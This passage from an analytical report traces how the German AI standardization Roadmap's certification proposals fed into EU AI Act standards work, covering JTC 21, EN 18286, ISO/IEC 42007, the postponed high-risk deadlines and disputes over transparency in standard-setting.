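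The plan for complex systems requires guidance on turning the risks of a whole system into requirements for its parts, a classification of protective functions such as error detection, and criteria for the test tools themselves. For example, a tool that adds less noise to the images than it reports would make all detectors look more robust than they are.

The remaining four deal with the organisation of testing:

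- Standards for AI systems should fit together with standards for testing them, but the two should remain separate.
- Testers and certifiers of cybersecurity and privacy in AI need defined qualifications.
- Developers, testing organisations and accreditation bodies, which check the competence of testing organisations, should work together more closely.
- Standards should fix the points in a system's life at which an assessment must take place.

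In 2020 the group asked for a standard for AI management systems. By 2022 an international committee was drafting one, ISO/IEC 42001, and the group could concentrate on connecting it with tests of the AI itself. The group no longer listed standards for AI assistants in public offices among its needs.

### Recommendation 1

The first of the Roadmap's six central recommendations was to develop, try out and standardise a "horizontal conformity assessment and certification programme for trustworthy AI systems". This recommendation succeeded the "Trusted AI" proposal of 2020. The programme would cover AI products and systems as well as organisations' management systems, and the certification procedure should also suit services and entire supply chains. The programme would use existing rules for accrediting certification bodies, so that other countries could recognise the certificates.

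DIN and DKE asked the federal government to pay for the certification procedure, for research, and for experts to take the results to European and international committees. The research would deal with four subjects in particular:

- **Uncertainty in neural networks.** The federal economics ministry did later fund work on this subject in a project that Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* describes, but this alone is not evidence that the Roadmap was the reason.
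- **Explainability and transparency.** Assessors need to know when they can trust an explanation.
- **Test tools for all dimensions, and the certification of these tools.** "Certified AI" worked on such tools too. Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern* later presented several, including one for fuzzing and one for assessing uncertainty, and a common platform to make tests repeatable.
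- **The combination of test results.** Separate certificates for the parts of a system do not add up to a certificate for the whole.

The last subject is difficult because the errors of two parts may be related. Suppose the detector misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians and the radar misses 500. If their errors are independent, the radar will miss about 5 percent of the 100 people whom the detector misses, so the car will overlook about five people. But both may have trouble with the same people, such as small children in the rain. In the worst case, the radar misses all 100, and the car overlooks twenty times as many people even though the separate test results are the same. Assessors would have to test the two parts together or find out how their errors are related.

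DIN and DKE wrote that enough preliminary work existed for the programme to begin immediately. This is only partly convincing. A programme could start with tests that already work, such as measuring recall on suitable images, but a general certificate for trustworthy AI would depend on answers to the research questions they had listed themselves. The recommendation also included no cost estimate.

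The national standards organisations and the BSI were to manage the programme jointly. DIN and DKE were thus recommending themselves, and Loevenich of the BSI had co-led the working group responsible for the subject. Fraunhofer IAIS would have no management role, but it could still benefit because the work was to focus on German certification projects that had already begun. The BSI's experience with IT security is a reasonable argument for giving it the task, but the recommendation includes no comparison with other arrangements.

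### Did the draft Act require certification?

DIN and DKE justified the recommendation by stating that the Commission's proposal "requires" a marketable conformity assessment and certification programme for all kinds of applications. Their own account of the draft does not support such a strong claim. They describe two procedures for high-risk systems that are not already subject to other product rules:

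- **Internal control:** A provider who has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards assesses the system itself and attaches the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. No outside organisation issues a certificate.
- **Assessment by a notified body:** If suitable standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them, an independent organisation authorised by a member state examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It has access to the training and test data and, if necessary, the source code. It may demand further tests before it issues a certificate, and it must approve later changes that could affect conformity.

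The draft was less strict than even this account suggests. Within this group of systems, Article 43 provided for notified bodies only for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Providers of most other systems, including software for sorting job applications, were to use internal control whether or not harmonised standards existed. AI in products such as medical devices would go through the existing procedures for those products, which can involve an outside assessor.

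The draft therefore required conformity assessment for high-risk systems, but third-party certification only for some of them. It did not require a single programme for all applications. Poretschkin later described the draft more accurately in a Fraunhofer IAIS press release for the Hannover Messe trade fair, saying that it made tests mandatory for high-risk systems. DIN's *German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary of the second edition, presents the programme as necessary for economic growth and the successful use of AI, but does not claim that the Act requires it.

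Loose terminology may explain part of the mistake. Early in the chapter on testing, DIN and DKE use "AI certification" for a range of conformity assessments, but a few pages later they define certification as the work of an independent third party. The claim is easier to defend under the broader meaning, although the draft did not prescribe a single programme.

A better argument for the recommendation is that a company assessing its own software needs a sound test method at least as much as an outside assessor does. Without one, it can choose an easy test, and customers may never find out. DIN and DKE mention a "neutrality principle", under which standards should be worded so that the provider, a customer or an independent organisation can apply them. Such standards would be useful for both self-assessment and outside assessment, so this argument does not depend on compulsory certification.

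Requiring an outside assessor for more systems would bring in people with less reason to overlook faults, but they cost money and there may be too few of them. DIN and DKE feared shortages at the notified bodies if the transition periods were too short. Companies can also seek certificates that the law does not require. Fraunhofer IAIS (2023) described plans for a voluntary quality seal that would also cover AI systems outside the high-risk class, for which the Act had far fewer rules.

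## From the Roadmap to European standards, 2021 to 2026

German organisations could introduce a voluntary seal by themselves, but the standards supporting the AI Act come from JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, in which Germany is one of many countries. The Roadmap could have influenced these standards by helping to create the committee, through people from Fraunhofer IAIS who worked on it, or through proposals that were included in its texts. A link is documented if a participant or an official record confirms it, and plausible if only the timing and content fit. If the Roadmap and a standard merely share a subject, there is no evidence of a link.

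### The founding of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, according to a reply from the European Commission to the European Ombudsman. In the second edition of the Roadmap, DIN and DKE trace the committee to recommendations in the first edition and in the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI. When CEN and CENELEC announced the committee, they also named the German Roadmap, along with their response to the White Paper and the roadmap of their focus group on AI.

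The Roadmap's part in the committee's founding is therefore documented, but it was probably not decisive. The focus group had been preparing European work on AI since 2019, and in April 2021 the Commission proposed a law that relied on European standards, so CEN and CENELEC would have needed such a committee anyway. The founding also does not show that the certification working group's ideas about testing reached European standards work.

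*KI-Standardisierung auf nationaler und internationaler Ebene* (Höhndorf, 2023) lists Sebastian Hallensleben from Germany as the chair of JTC 21, a prominent position. But the four working groups draft the texts, and France led two of them, while Luxembourg and the United Kingdom led one each. The Danish standards body runs the secretariat.

### What the Commission asked for

In May 2023 the Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a formal request for standards. The European Commission's *Anhänge des Durchführungsbeschlusses der Kommission über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023) list ten subjects:

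1. Risk management
2. Quality and governance of data
3. Automatic logging of events
4. Transparency and information for users
5. Human oversight
6. Accuracy
7. Robustness
8. Cybersecurity
9. Quality management, including monitoring after the sale
10. Conformity assessment

The Commission required the standards to contain, where necessary, test procedures, criteria that others can check objectively, and practical methods for assessing compliance. "Accuracy" meant a system's ability to perform its task, and statistical accuracy was only one possible measure. Software that sorts job applications could be right about 95 percent of all applicants and still reject most of the suitable ones, if few applicants are suitable.

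For conformity assessment, the standards had to cover both self-assessment by providers and assessment with outside experts, and set criteria for the assessors' competence. Five months earlier, in the second edition, DIN and DKE had similarly asked for standards that both providers and outsiders can apply, and for defined qualifications for testers. Influence from the second edition is plausible, but the draft AI Act is a simpler explanation. It already provided for both kinds of assessment, and most of the ten subjects match its requirements for high-risk systems.

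The Commission replaced the request in June 2025, after the Act had become law.

### Who sits on the committees

The German mirror committee on AI, which agrees on Germany's position for JTC 21, had more than 100 experts in November 2022. In March of that year, it had set up a group on AI quality and test methods. DIN's *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der ersten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024) lists this group among the new bodies that address the needs identified in the first edition. It therefore documents a link between the Roadmap and a permanent committee in the certification working group's subject area.

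The group's membership is less clear. Höhndorf, the deputy chair of the mirror committee, worked on AI conformity assessment at IABG. The overview names the chair, Tarek Besold, and a DIN project manager, but nobody from Fraunhofer IAIS or the Lamarr Institute. Fraunhofer IAIS works with DIN in the "Certified AI" project, so its staff may well be among the ordinary members of the German group.

The available evidence does not show how many people, if any, Fraunhofer IAIS or the Lamarr Institute sent to JTC 21 itself. When the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the affiliations of the committee's experts, the Commission replied that the responsible department held no documents showing them.

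### Four documents on testing and certification

Four later documents come particularly close to the working group's proposals. The last two columns grade the evidence.

| Document | Subject | Status | Link to the Roadmap | Part played by Fraunhofer IAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIN SPEC 92006 | Requirements for AI test tools | Project under way in December 2024 | Documented | Plausible |
| CEN/CLC/TR 17894 | Conformity assessment of AI | Published in December 2024 | Documented only by DIN | Missing |
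| EN 18286 (draft: prEN 18286) | Quality management for the AI Act | Listed in the Official Journal in October 2026 | Missing | Missing |
| ISO/IEC 42007 | How to develop conformity assessment schemes | Project begun in November 2024 | Plausible | Missing |

**DIN SPEC 92006** responds to the second edition's call for criteria for test tools. DIN's *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024) lists it among the projects that implement that edition. Fraunhofer IAIS develops test tools in "Certified AI", so it may have started the project or contributed to it, but DIN names no initiator. DIN's overview gives only the document's title, not its requirements. There is no evidence that JTC 21 adopted the document.

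CEN/CLC/TR 17894 is a technical report, so it reviews existing practice and gaps but sets no requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes several levels of control. A provider must meet the requirements for its AI system, a certification body must meet requirements for carrying out assessments, and an accreditation body checks the certification body. In the report, the preferred standard for outside assessments of high-risk systems is ISO/IEC 17065, which covers bodies that certify products, processes and services.

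One of the report's arguments also resembles the Roadmap's case for process tests. Nobody can test software exhaustively, so assessors of medical software have long examined how a manufacturer develops and monitors it. But this argument comes from experience with medical devices, not from the Roadmap. The report's foreword names no German authors. The project belonged to the working group led by Luxembourg, and one of the report's examples is GDPR-CARPA, Luxembourg's data protection certificate. DIN counts the report as a result of the Roadmap's second edition, but this is weak evidence of the Roadmap's influence because other countries had their own reasons to write the report.

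**EN 18286** sets out how providers should organise their work so that their AI systems comply with the Act. DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the contents list of the German draft, includes chapters on the responsibilities of management, design and development, verification, data, suppliers, and monitoring after the sale. A section on changes planned in advance resembles the working group's idea of structured updates. Another section covers reporting serious incidents, and an annex covers consulting affected people about their fundamental rights.

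This is close to what the working group called a process test in 2020. But German influence isn't needed to explain the resemblance, because the Act requires a quality management system and the Commission asked for a standard on it. DIN does not list EN 18286 among the projects that carry out the second edition's central recommendations.

The working group had originally asked for a standard on AI management systems. The international one, ISO/IEC 42001, has also become a European standard (CEN, *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, 2026). It helps any organisation develop or use AI responsibly, while EN 18286 is for providers who have to comply with the Act. An annex to the draft of EN 18286 explains how the two standards are related.

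**ISO/IEC 42007** is the closest in aim to the second edition's first recommendation, a general certification programme. The project will give guidance to those who want to develop a conformity assessment scheme, which sets out what an assessor checks, by which methods, and what the certificate means. It will not create a scheme itself. According to DIN's *Informationstechnologie*, a joint group of the international AI committee and ISO's committee on conformity assessment is responsible, and a German group on basic standards and conformity follows its work, so German participation is documented. The project began almost two years after the second edition, so the Roadmap could plausibly have influenced it, but no evidence links it to the Roadmap or to Fraunhofer IAIS.

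### Automated tests and MISSION KI

Fraunhofer IAIS's role is easier to establish in later German work on automated testing. *Vorstellung der Ad-Hoc-Gruppe KI-Prüfung* (Heß, September 2024) presented a new group on AI testing within a digital standards initiative of DIN and DKE. Heß worked for MISSION KI, a national initiative that was also developing a voluntary minimum standard for trustworthy AI and testing it on real applications. The plan was to link the group with several existing projects, including "Certified AI".

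The group wanted standards that a computer can read. Suppose a standard required a pedestrian detector to have a recall of at least 98.5 percent on a specified set of images. A test platform would take this value from the standard, run the detector on the images, and compare the result with the requirement. The developers could repeat the test automatically after each update, which would help keep a certificate up to date.

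Max Pintz of the University of Bonn and Fraunhofer IAIS spoke about such platforms at a workshop in November 2024. DKE's *SMART Standards für skalierbare KI-Prüfung* (2024) lists the talk and places Pintz in the Fraunhofer IAIS team for AI assurance and certification. The talk contributed to the German discussion, but it does not show that this work shaped the text of a European standard.

The approach also has limits. Heß excluded the organisation's processes and the way it collects data, which a computer cannot easily check. A computer can check properties of the model only after a standard states a measurable requirement for them.

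### DIN's own count

DIN has published figures on how many of the Roadmap's needs led to action. It counts 83 needs in the first edition, 46 of them addressed to standards committees, and 122 in the second, 88 of them for standards committees. It sorts these into categories such as "implemented", "partly implemented" and "in preparation". The largest category for the second edition covers 35 percent of the 88, so DIN regarded at most 31 as fully implemented by December 2024. It also reports that the work brought AI experts into standardization, 181 after the first edition and 346 after the second. Most joined temporary groups, but 40 joined standards committees after the first edition and 85 after the second.

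DIN is judging its own work here, and its overviews contain no criteria for deciding when a project implements a need. Some of the matches are generous. For example, DIN lists "Certified AI" as the result of the 2020 "Trusted AI" programme, although Fraunhofer IAIS and the BSI were already preparing that project when the Roadmap came out.

The second edition recommended a certification programme, for which DIN names a project called AICRIS and the international standard ISO/IEC 42006. This standard is for organisations that audit AI management systems, so it covers only part of the recommendation. Höhndorf listed it as a committee draft in May 2023, five months after the second edition, so work on it had probably begun before that edition appeared. DIN's figures are good evidence of activity on the Roadmap's subjects, but they are of little help in judging how much of it would have happened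 without the Roadmap.

### The timetable in December 2026

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the standards by April 2025 but missed the deadline. The new request extended it to August 2026, according to CEN and CENELEC slides published by the Council of the EU. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply that same month, so companies would have had almost no time to prepare.

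In October 2025 the two bodies decided to speed up work on the AI standards. A European standard normally goes through an enquiry, in which the national members comment on the draft, and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the AI standards could skip the formal vote if the enquiry was positive. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. This saves time, but a draft may be published unchanged even if a country finds a real weakness in it. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary.

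EN 18286 was the first standard to complete the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October through a Commission decision in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A provider of software for sorting job applications can now follow it to gain a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, but the standard does not specify how accurate the software has to be.

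The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview dated 21 October, describes the other standards requested for high-risk systems as still under development. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) show that drafts on risk management and logging had reached the enquiry stage in May. JTC 21 has also finished other documents. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published and 35 under development, but these include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists.

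The delay also changed the law. The "Digital Omnibus on AI", which Parliament approved on 16 June 2026 according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
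| AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Six years after the certification working group called for a programme of standards and tests, the first harmonised standard deals with a provider's organisation. Standards for testing products are taking longer, roughly as expected given the research problems the group had described.

### Common specifications

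Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not meet the request or do not protect fundamental rights well enough. Providers who follow these specifications also benefit from a presumption of conformity.

DIN and DKE opposed such specifications in the second edition. Their general argument for standardization is that rules will suit the market and find acceptance only if experts from industry, research, government and society are involved early. Rules written by the Commission could lose this advantage. DIN and DKE also had an institutional interest in opposing common specifications, which would take work away from the standards bodies.

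The Commission kept the power so that providers would have a practical way to comply even if the standards bodies failed to deliver. The Act describes common specifications as an exceptional fallback. The missed deadline has since strengthened the Commission's case. Officials might not have produced good test methods any faster, because they would have faced the same unsolved technical problems. But without the fallback, a few reluctant participants could delay a standard indefinitely, and providers would have to prove compliance without one.

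### Who writes the rules

The case for leaving the work to standards bodies depends on who takes part in them. In a complaint to the Ombudsman in 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory described AI standard-setting as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the representation of society's interests. It argued that because harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016, the public should be able to see who writes them.

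The Commission replied that standardization is a private, consensus-based activity and that it may not interfere in the technical content. It does supervise the process. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have involved small companies and civil society. For the AI Act, the Commission also assesses the finished standards with its own staff and no longer relies on outside consultants. These measures are useful for checking whether a standard complies with the law, but they do not ensure that the committee is balanced.

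JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness reviews the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to bring more people into the work. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) hosts the newsletter, which had reached its twelfth edition by December 2025. Information helps, but a trade union or consumer group still has to pay someone to attend meetings for several years, which is much easier for a large company.

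The second edition likewise calls for broad participation by industry, science, government and society. DIN and DKE also want more German experts on international committees so that German interests receive enough attention. These aims can conflict. For example, adding ten engineers from German carmakers would give Germany more influence but would not help consumers.

On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If the affiliations of the experts involved became public, people could check whether anyone from Fraunhofer IAIS or the Lamarr Institute had helped to write the standards.
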